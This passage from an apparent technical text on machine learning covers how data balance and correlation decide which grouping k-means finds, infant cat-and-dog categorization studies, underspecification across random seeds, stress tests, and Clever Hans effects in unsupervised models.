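Larger networks and more training images do not seem to reduce the bias. In the 2023 results, DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, scored higher than the earlier DINO on shape and no better on colour. Even if scale led a network to give all four attributes of Clevr-4 equal shares of the distance, that would only bring back the tie on the square.

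Tests on recent models show the same pattern. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) clustered photographs of 30 species at a time using DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2. Without being given the number of species, the best pipeline found about 33 groups of birds and 37 of mammals, with V-measure scores of 0.95 and 0.94 (V-measure is the same as the NMI defined earlier). DINOv3 therefore works well for a user who wants to group these animals by species. *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026) tried 41 feature extractors on images of milling tools, scoring them with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. DINOv3 scored highest on the shape of the tool's head, with 0.34, but only 0.10 on its profile, where an older network trained on labels scored 0.33.

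Models that combine vision with language have the same problem. In *CIM-Embed* (2026), embeddings from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a V-measure of 0.89 for object categories but 0.51 for groupings by particular attributes. The best general-purpose model in the comparison reached 0.53 on the attributes, while a model trained specifically to group by requested attributes reached 0.95. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) measured how much information about an image survives in its embedding. The 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored 32.9 and 33.2 out of 100. When the larger one received the question together with the image, its score rose to 65.6.

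Current models can detect attributes that their embeddings play down. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) had models describe the Clevr-4 images by one criterion at a time, then grouped the images using the descriptions. The groupings were scored with chance-corrected mutual information, where 1 is a perfect match. They scored 0.86 against the key for shape, 0.79 for colour, 0.52 for texture and 0.30 for count. The researchers revised the texture prompt once after checking early results against the key. Each grouping barely matched the other three keys, with an average score of 0.01. All four groupings came from the same images and models, with only the criterion in the prompt changed.

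## How the mix of examples decides which grouping is found

A different set of photographs can change the grouping even if the network and the clustering method stay the same. On the original square, all four combinations of species and colour are equally common. In a real collection, the two attributes might be correlated, with most of the white animals being dogs, or one attribute might be imbalanced, with most of the animals being cats. Only the imbalance affects which of the two splits scores better under k-means.

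### When most white animals are dogs

Suppose a shelter has 95 white dogs, 95 black cats, 5 white cats and 5 black dogs. Half of the 200 animals are dogs and half are white. If we code species as +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and colour as +1 for white and −1 for black, the correlation r is the average of species times colour, which is 0.9 here. White dogs and black cats each make up (1 + r)/4 of the animals, and white cats and black dogs each make up (1 − r)/4.

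When we group by species, every animal matches its centre in species, so the only error comes from colour. The dogs' average colour is r. Since every colour code has a square of 1, the mean squared distance from that average is 1 − r². The cats' average colour is −r, which gives the same error. Grouping by colour swaps the roles of the two attributes and changes nothing else:

$$J_{\text{species}} = J_{\text{colour}} = 1 - r^2$$

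So the two splits tie at every value of r. They group the white dogs and the black cats the same way but differ on the rest, which make up (1 − r)/2 of the animals.

| Correlation r | Objective value of either split | Share of animals on which the splits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The groups become tighter as the correlation rises, so the objective value falls, but a low value does not show that k-means has found the attribute the user wanted. At r = 0.9, the grouping of the ten unusual animals barely affects the objective. All 1,024 ways of dividing them between the two groups score within 0.005 of the best. By contrast, moving one white dog into the wrong group of the species split adds 0.038.

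Only those ten animals can show which rule is in use, so someone who labels a few animals at random will mostly label uninformative ones. If the shelter later takes in animals whose colour is unrelated to their species, the two rules will disagree about 50% of them instead of 5%. At r = 1 the collection contains no white cats or black dogs, so no example distinguishes the rules. K-means then puts its centres on the white dogs and the black cats, and a white cat that arrives later is equally far from both centres.

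### When most of the animals are cats

Now suppose colour is evenly split and unrelated to species, but 80% of the animals are cats. The average species code is −0.6. Each colour group has the same mix of cats and dogs as the whole collection, so splitting by colour leaves an error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 in species. Splitting by species leaves the full error of 1.00 in colour. K-means therefore groups the animals by colour.

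If a share p of the animals has one value of an attribute, its variance is v = 4p(1 − p). This is largest, at 1, when the attribute is evenly split. Correlation and balance then fit into one pair of formulas:

$$J_{\text{species}} = v_{\text{colour}}\,(1-r^2), \qquad J_{\text{colour}} = v_{\text{species}}\,(1-r^2)$$

Correlation multiplies both values by the same factor, so which one is smaller depends only on balance. When the attributes are on the same scale, the algorithm groups the photographs by the more balanced one. An attribute that hardly varies among the photographs adds little to the distances between them, so it has low salience in that collection.

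An 80/20 imbalance has the same effect on this comparison as shrinking the species axis by 20%, because both reduce the variance along that axis to 0.64 of its original value. Standardising each feature would remove this effect and restore the tie, but it requires a separate feature for species, which embeddings of real photographs seldom have.

Other objectives respond differently to the imbalance. The table compares several of them on 40 white cats, 40 black cats, 10 white dogs and 10 black dogs.

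| Objective | Species split | Colour split | Preferred split |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.64 | Colour |
| Category utility (higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.25 | Colour |
| Min-sum, the total distance within groups (lower is better) | 3,400 | 1,600 | Colour |
| K-centre, the largest distance from any animal to its centre (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Weakest link (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |

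The last two depend only on which positions are occupied, not on how many animals share each one. Latent class models, which look for groups within which the features are unrelated, also produce a tie. They choose the groups that make the data most probable, and with two yes-or-no features either split can reproduce the proportions at the four corners exactly. Switching to one of these objectives removes the preference for colour but doesn't create one for species.

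### Infants who look at cats and dogs

Psychologists have tested how the mix of examples affects infants, who know very little about cats and dogs. In *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) used infants' tendency to look longer at new things. Each of 24 infants aged three or four months saw twelve photographs, either all of cats or all of dogs, in six pairs shown for 15 seconds each. A new cat and a new dog then appeared side by side in two ten-second trials. Infants who had seen cats spent 65.1% of their looking time on the dog, which suggests that they had formed a category of cats that excluded dogs. Infants who had seen dogs showed no preference, spending 50.2% of their looking time on the cat.

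Further groups of infants helped to rule out simpler explanations. Infants who had seen neither kind beforehand did not prefer dogs to cats, and others could tell one dog from another and one cat from another. Infants who had seen dogs also looked longer at a bird than at a new dog, so they had formed some category of dogs, though it apparently included cats. These results were weak evidence of an asymmetry on their own, because the scores after dogs varied so widely that the two percentages did not differ significantly.

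Quinn and colleagues suspected that the dog pictures were more varied than the cat pictures. Mothers who visited the laboratory rated how typical each animal was, and their ratings varied more for the dogs. The researchers then picked two sets of twelve dogs whose ratings varied no more than the cats'. Infants who saw these sets spent 63.4% and 65.1% of their looking time on the new cat, so their category of dogs now excluded cats.

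#### A network that reconstructs what it sees

Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, reproduced the effect with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input was ten measurements of each photograph, such as nose width, ear length and leg length, which the network compressed into eight internal units. Mareschal and colleagues treated reconstruction error as the equivalent of looking time, on the theory that an infant looks at a picture until some internal version of it is good enough. They trained 50 networks on cats and 50 on dogs, using twelve pictures presented in pairs, as with the infants. Networks trained on cats made much larger errors on new dogs than on new cats, while those trained on dogs did nearly as well on new cats as on new dogs.

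The ranges of the measurements may explain this. On a scale from 0 to 1, nose width averaged 0.53 for dogs (standard deviation 0.20) and 0.24 for cats (standard deviation 0.07). Nearly every cat's nose was therefore within the usual range for dogs, but most dogs' noses were outside the usual range for cats. Across all ten measurements, 9 of the 18 cats fell within two standard deviations of the dogs' averages, but only 2 of the 18 dogs fell within two standard deviations of the cats'. A network learns to reconstruct the range of values in its training examples, so training on dogs covers most cats, but not the other way round.

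The model also predicted that the asymmetry would persist with a mixture of eight animals of one kind and four of the other, although one might expect a few dogs among the cats to sharpen the contrast between them or to make infants accept dogs as familiar. Mareschal and colleagues then tested 48 infants with the same mixtures and found the predicted asymmetry. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002) later confirmed another of the model's predictions, that when infants learn the two categories one after the other, the interference between them is unequal.

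#### Reversing the asymmetry

Variety alone might explain these results, because the more varied category was also the one whose range included the other. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, separated the two explanations by choosing other breeds and slightly altering an equal number of cat and dog pictures. The first set combined cats that differed greatly from one another with dogs that were similar, so the cats' measurements varied about three times as much and covered most of the dogs' range. In the second set, the dogs varied 1.4 times as much as the cats, but the two ranges barely overlapped. The table gives the share of looking time that infants spent on a new animal from the category they had not seen, or had seen less often.

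| Study | Pictures | After cats | After dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn and colleagues | Varied dogs whose range covers most cats | 65.1% | 50.2% |
| Mareschal and colleagues | The same pictures, eight of one kind and four of the other | 58.3% | 47.7% |
| French and colleagues | Varied cats whose range covers most dogs | 56.1% | 72.7% |
| French and colleagues | Varied dogs, little overlap with cats | 61.3% | 63.0% |

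Every figure higher than 58% differs reliably from 50%, and the others do not. The asymmetry reversed when the cats covered the dogs' range. It vanished when neither range covered the other, although the dogs were still more varied. This suggests that the asymmetry comes from one range including the other rather than from a difference in variety. The earlier result with matched dogs fits either explanation, since less varied dogs would also cover fewer cats.

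French and colleagues also showed both sets of pictures to ten adults, telling them only that the pictures came from two categories. All ten sorted them into cats and dogs, and none made more than one mistake in 36 pictures. The photographs that had shifted the infants' category boundary had no visible effect on the adults, who already knew the categories.

These experiments have limited bearing on the choice between species and colour. The infants learned one category, whose breadth depended on the mix of examples, rather than dividing a mixed pile into two groups. French and colleagues also chose animals with a fairly uniform spread of colours, so colour was a weak alternative basis for grouping. In a related study, *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001), infants formed separate categories of cats and dogs from outlines alone.

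#### Rival accounts and limits

Most of the groups had only twelve infants, and the same few researchers ran most of the studies, but researchers in other laboratories have found the effect too. *The importance of feature distribution and correlation* (Mermillod, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2013) reports that Furrer and Younger (2005) reproduced it in four-month-olds but not in ten-month-olds. It may last longer in other tasks, since French and colleagues cite an experiment with toy animals in which nine-month-olds still showed it.

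The inclusion explanation is less certain than the asymmetry itself. Mermillod, who had worked on the 2004 experiments, and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on new data in which the cats' range still lay inside the dogs'. In the new data, the ten measurements were correlated within each species, as they are in real animals, where a bigger head usually comes with longer legs. The asymmetry disappeared, and networks trained on either species made larger errors on the other. Inclusion alone is therefore not enough to produce the asymmetry in the model. Mermillod and colleagues suspect that the original measurements had lost most of these correlations because the animals in the photographs differed in scale and pose.

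They suggest that four-month-olds cannot yet use correlations between features but ten-month-olds can, which would explain why the asymmetry disappears with age. Furrer and Younger had attributed the change to what older infants know about cats and dogs. At the time, nobody had tested the two explanations against each other. As independent evidence for the first, Mareschal and French (2000), in *Mechanisms of categorization in infancy*, report that both ten-month-olds and autoencoders used correlations to divide items into separate categories.

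The mix of examples also includes what an infant has seen outside the laboratory. In *Contributions of attentional style and previous experience to 4-month-old infants’ categorization*, Kovack-Lesh, Oakes and McMurray tested 122 infants and found that whether they learned a category of cats that excluded dogs was related to having a cat at home and to how often they looked back and forth between the two pictures. In *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*, Westermann and Mareschal (2014) describe a model that accounts for the influence of experience at home by linking two autoencoders, one that learns quickly during the experiment and one that learns slowly from everyday life.

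The arrangement of the examples matters too. Sučević, Althaus and Plunkett (2022), in *Discovering category boundaries*, cite a 2005 study by Oakes and Ribar in which four-month-olds distinguished cats from dogs after seeing the pictures in pairs but not after seeing the same pictures one at a time. In their own experiment, 82 ten-month-olds all saw the same eight invented creatures, which belonged to two categories. Infants who saw one creature at a time showed no sign of learning the categories. Pairs from the same category helped somewhat, and pairs from different categories helped most.

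### Choosing which animals to photograph

French and colleagues moved the infants' category boundary by changing the pictures, mostly through their choice of breeds. The balance formula suggests a similar method for k-means. If the shelter wants to group by species, it can photograph equal numbers of cats and dogs, chosen so that 80% are white. The species split then has a lower objective value (0.64) than the colour split (1.00). If every animal is white, colour can't affect the grouping. The photographer who wants to group by coat colour can instead photograph mostly cats, with an even mix of colours.

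When the photographs already exist, weights can do the same job. Each animal i gets a weight $w_i$, and the centres become weighted averages:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in C_k} w_i\,\lVert x_i - \mu_k\rVert^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

On the original square, giving every white animal a weight of 4 and every black one a weight of 1 makes 80% of the total weight white. Grouping by species then has a lower k-means error than grouping by colour, 0.64 against 1.00. Setting these weights requires knowing each animal's colour but not its species, so the method is most useful when the unwanted attribute is easy to measure. Here, a program can estimate coat colour from the brightness of the fur. If the black animals instead have a weight of 0, k-means separates the white cats from the white dogs, and each black animal can then be assigned to the nearer centre. With real embeddings, this depends on species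 affecting black and white animals' values in roughly the same way.

Correlation between the attributes weakens the method. In the shelter with 95 white dogs and 95 black cats, giving white animals a weight of 4 also puts 77% of the total weight on dogs. Both attributes are then unbalanced, and the species split's value is only 10% below the colour split's, compared with 36% on the square.

It would be better to remove the correlation first. The shelter could photograph another 90 white cats and 90 black dogs, bringing every combination to 95, or it could give each of the ten existing photos of these animals a weight of 19. Either step restores the original square, in which the two groupings tie. The groupings then differ enough for a user to see which one k-means has returned, and changing the balance of examples can favor one over the other.

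Collecting more photographs is usually better than weighting the existing ones. With a weight of 19, one blurred photograph of a white cat counts as much as 19 photographs of white dogs. To find the ten unusual animals that need this weight, the user also has to know the species and colour of all 200, which amounts to having sorted them already. A shelter that collects new photographs can ask for white cats instead. Weights make sense when the existing photographs are already labelled and the aim is to train a model for new ones.

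#### More photographs of the same kind

A larger collection with the same proportions does not help, because the k-means objective is an average and depends only on those proportions. If the shelter photographs 2,000 animals instead of 200 and r is still 0.9, both splits still have a value of 0.19 and disagree on 5% of the animals. The number of unusual animals rises from 10 to 100, but this helps only if someone looks for them.

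More data can make an unwanted grouping more certain. Suppose that 55% of animals are cats, colour is evenly split, and the user wants to group by species. Colour has a slight advantage in the population, but in about 36% of random batches of 100 animals, chance reverses that advantage and the user gets the species split. This happens in about 2.5% of batches of 1,000 and practically never in batches of 10,000.

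A wider search can change the proportions if they come from how the examples were collected. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that arise in sampling from those that exist in the world. If a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds, the correlation comes from sampling, and pictures from other photographers will weaken it. But waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds, so even a random sample will show most of them there. Somebody who wants to group by bird rather than background needs to seek out pictures of waterbirds on land. The survey also points out that the background is the relevant feature for somebody who wants to group by habitat, in which case the bird is a distraction.

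A handful of such pictures may not be enough if the user is also training the network. The survey reports that very large networks trained with labels can memorise the few examples that break a correlation and keep relying on the background for all the others.

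## Models that match in testing and differ after the data change

In the shelter where nearly all the white animals are dogs, a rule based on species and a rule based on colour give almost the same answers until a different mix of animals arrives. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an epidemic forecast simple enough to work out by hand.

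### Two forecasts from the same case counts

The SIR model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S-\frac{I}{D},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

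Suppose the counts grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling every three and a half days. A slow-recovery model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits this growth, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. So does a fast-recovery model with β = 0.7 and D = 2, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Starting from 10 cases in a city of a million, the slow-recovery model predicts 545 infected people on day 20 and the fast-recovery model predicts 542, a difference too small for any real case count to detect.

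Infections peak when each infected person infects one other on average, which happens once S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

With D = 10, βD is 3 and the peak is about 30% of the city, or 300,000 people infected at once. With D = 2, βD is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%, or 45,000 people.

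D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the squared error. The fitted pair depended on the starting value of D, and some pairs that fitted the data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The disagreement did not come from a wrong model, because the same equations had produced the data. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious. Someone who knew that patients remain infectious for about ten days would plan for the larger peak.

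### How stress tests work

A stress test evaluates how a model behaves on cases that ordinary held-out data do not test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types, which we can apply to a program that names the species in a shelter's photographs.

A stratified evaluation divides the ordinary test set by some attribute, such as white cats and black cats, and scores each part separately. A shifted evaluation scores the program on a collection that differs from the training data in a specific way, such as photographs from another shelter or pixelated copies of the old ones. A contrastive evaluation alters one input at a time. The tester might recolour a black cat white and check whether the program still labels it a cat, which could expose a reliance on colour that an average over many photographs would hide.

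D'Amour and colleagues run these tests on models that differ only in their random seed and score about the same on ordinary data. If the models' test results vary, that points to underspecification, whereas an equal decline in all of them would suggest a structural failure.

### Fifty classifiers that differ only in their seed

In experiments first reported in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

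| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.5) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, where the standard deviation was 0.11 points. On ObjectNet they varied only about twice as much as on ordinary images of the same kinds of object, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the shift. Pairs of copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ordinary ones. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because models that are usually wrong have more ways to differ.

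The researchers found similar variation in medical images. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images, even after allowing for the smaller sample (p = 0.007). Two of the networks predicted risks that matched the actual rates of disease almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly in how well they did so on the new one. The evidence from ten networks for skin conditions is weaker, because variation in accuracy exceeded what chance would produce for one skin type (p = 0.03) but not for three others.

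D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. All 100 models did about equally well on the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. But the correlation between their gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was only weakly related to gender correlation on both tasks, so a model did not need strong stereotypes to score well.

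The problem also affects models simpler than neural networks, such as polygenic risk scores, which are usually weighted sums of genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that they predict a trait equally well, so analysts group similar variants and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 scores for eye pressure by varying which variants they kept. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The scores' rankings in the two populations were only weakly correlated (Spearman's ρ = 0.135, where 1 would be an identical ranking). The standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice among the British participants and no better among the others.

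In a calculation for a simplified type of network, two networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data. Yet for either network, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. This suggests that a stress test result applies only to the model tested, so a retrained copy needs its own test.

### Seed variation in newer models

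Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, repeated this kind of experiment on a speech-recognition system built around a language model with 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using a different random seed each time. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed mainly changed the order of the examples and which units were randomly switched off during training.

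On held-out audiobook recordings, the word error rates of the six models differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds. A researcher who trained only one model and estimated the uncertainty from its test recordings would have reported an interval 1.76 points wide.

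This affects claims that one method is better than another. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) add seed variation to the standard error of the difference between two methods that outline organs or tumours in medical images:

$$SE^2 = \frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,s_A s_B\,r}{n}+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

Here n is the number of test images, s is a method's spread across images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. Testing more images shrinks only the fraction. If δ is one percentage point for both methods, the standard error cannot fall below 1.4 points however many images the researchers test, and a method with a one-point lead still has about a 24% chance of being the worse one. In the simulations, a method needed a lead of more than three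 points to support a claim that it was better. Sanchez and colleagues took their value of δ from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, and they expect δ to be smaller for larger datasets.

Models with similar accuracy can also learn patterns that experts would reject. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 men with prostate cancer. Clinicians expect survival not to improve as cancer stage rises, all else being equal. Two types of model trained on the same data violated this expectation in quite different ways. Building the clinicians' expectations into the training did not reduce performance, so the data were also compatible with a plausible model.

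### Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. Machine-learning researchers use the name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such models among those trained without task labels.

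#### Chest X-rays with writing on them

Their first case imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all of patients without COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed the disease. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions, turned each X-ray into an embedding, and a classifier learned to detect COVID-19 from the embeddings.

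Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over infected and uninfected patients. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images it misclassified 40% of uninfected patients as having COVID-19. That rate comes from only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 61%. The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignored the lungs and called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have scored 82% on the same test.

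To find out what PubMedCLIP was using, Kauffmann and colleagues applied a method called BiLRP, which explains why two images have similar embeddings. It measures similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the embeddings number by number and adds up the results. It then works backwards through the network, layer by layer, dividing each contribution among the pairs of features that produced it:

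$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the kth number in the embedding of image x, and LRP divides that number among the parts of the image. The symbol ⊗ means pairing every part of one image with every part of the other and multiplying their shares.

Suppose two X-rays have embeddings (4, 1) and (3, 2), so their similarity is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14. In X-ray A, writing in the corner contributes (3, 0) to the embedding and the lungs contribute (1, 1). In X-ray B, the writing contributes (3, 0) and the lungs contribute (0, 2). Most of the similarity comes from the writing in the two images, which contributes 3 × 3 = 9 of the 14. The lungs in both images contribute 2, and the lungs in A combined with the writing in B contribute the other 3.

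Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find this pattern in the real X-rays. PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because both images in each pair had text-like annotations. They show only two such pairs, and an attribution cannot by itself prove that the annotations caused the false alarms.

Their experiment on trucks is stronger evidence, because they changed both the images and the network. BiLRP indicated that the original CLIP compared garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs. When the researchers added the logo to every truck image, accuracy in telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo was 85.0%.

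SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained by matching altered copies of images, did not respond to the logo, but they did respond to people in photographs of fish. This is another case of feature suppression, since a person in the middle of a photograph is often enough to match two crops of it. On a test set of only fish photographs with people in them, balanced across species, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

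#### Defects that vanish when the image improves

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a detector of manufacturing defects. It stores images of faultless products and scores each new image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the closest stored ones. Images that score above a threshold count as defective. On five kinds of product, including bottles and toothbrushes, the detector missed 4% of defects. After the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images that smooths jagged edges, it missed 26%.

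Part of each score had come from fine-grained noise in the background. Suppose the detector flags any product that scores above 10, and a scratch adds 8 to the score and noise adds 4. The product scores 12 and is flagged. If smoothing cuts the noise to 1, the score falls to 9 and the detector misses the same scratch. Because smoothing lowers the scores of all images, a lower threshold might have caught some of the missed defects. Kauffmann and colleagues instead blurred the images before the detector measured the distances, which almost eliminated the difference between the two methods of shrinking.

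#### Underspecification or a fixed bias

Kauffmann and colleagues blame these failures mainly on inductive biases in the learning methods, and less on the data. Their experiments used a single released copy of each network, so they cannot show whether the failures vary between training runs. CLIP's bias toward using text in images is probably the same for every seed, because that text often helps to match an image to its caption.

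In the COVID-19 case, the data were part of the problem, since nearly all the uninfected patients came from one source and all the infected ones from another. Models trained directly on COVID-19 labels had similar trouble. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how University of Washington researchers audited hundreds of these models, checking whether they relied on arrows and other medically irrelevant marks. Retraining PubMedCLIP with several random seeds and comparing the false alarms would show whether underspecification also contributed.

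The defect detector has no random seed, so rebuilding the same design from the same images gives the same detector with the same fault. But a developer has to choose how to measure distance, and the usual score gives little reason to prefer one option. The table shows F1, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| How the detector measures distance | F1, original images | F1, improved images |
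|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences between pixels | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Fourth powers of the differences | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Squared differences after blurring | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The three detectors without blurring perform almost equally well on the original images, but the best of them there does worst on the improved images. The task is underspecified for a developer choosing among these three. Whether a failure counts as underspecification or as a fixed bias therefore depends on which candidates we include, as it did for Goodman's "grue".

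### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

One might object that these are special cases and that models with better ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. R², which is 1 when ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy exactly, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a newly collected version of the test set and 0.984 for models that classified satellite images from later years.

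This result is compatible with the experiments on seeds because Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy was almost the same. If accuracy on shifted data has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large collection of models, then even with an R² of 0.99, the deviations from the line have a standard deviation of 1 point. That is about nine times the variation in ordinary accuracy among the 50 ResNet-50 copies. Ordinary accuracy is still a good guide for choosing between architectures. Switching from ResNet-50 to BiT doubled accuracy on ObjectNet, while changing the seed moved it by a fraction of a point.

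The line also fits poorly for some shifts. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue slides from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models that scored 95% on ordinary test data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new slides. The spread remained after they averaged ten runs of each model, so much of it came from differences between types of model. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line's R² was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for those trained from scratch.

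More recent work questions what the straight lines show. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a line can result from pooling very different examples. They searched shifted test sets and found groups of examples on which the relationship fails. Such a search could find these groups by chance, but they report that the examples within a group shared a recognisable meaning. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks do not include the shifts that would hurt a model that relies on spurious features.

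With such a shift, the line can even slope downwards, meaning that models with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. In the earlier example of cats on red blankets and dogs on grass, the program that uses the background scores 100%, and the one that uses the animal's shape scores 97.5%. If the background elsewhere has nothing to do with species, the first program drops to 50% while the second keeps its score. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce a downward slope.

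Users may also care about properties other than accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared how well 56 image models detect inputs unlike anything in their training data. Among models less accurate than a standard ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to detect such inputs better (ρ = 0.38). Above that level of accuracy, the correlation was close to zero and slightly negative (ρ = −0.08).

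Two stress tests can also seem to agree more than they do, because a language model with better ordinary performance tends to do better on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore subtracts the part of each result that ordinary performance predicts before comparing the tests. D'Amour and colleagues effectively held ordinary performance constant in their BERT experiments and found that results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, so a developer should test for the particular shift that matters.

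### Whether larger models vary less

Another objection is that the 2020 experiments used models that are small by current standards. There is some evidence that larger models vary less. BiT copies disagreed with one another on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images, which is about half as often as ResNet-50 copies, or less. Their accuracy varied a third as much as ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more than twice as much on images with altered contrast.

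Ginjala and colleagues repeated their speech experiment with a model four times as large. Its error rates on Common Voice spanned 2.66 points, compared with 8.57 for the smaller model. However, they trained the larger model with only three seeds instead of six, and fewer runs usually cover a narrower range. If the results follow a bell curve, these ranges correspond to a drop in standard deviation of roughly half, from about 3.4 points to 1.6. On ordinary recordings, the larger model's runs still differed by only 0.06 points.

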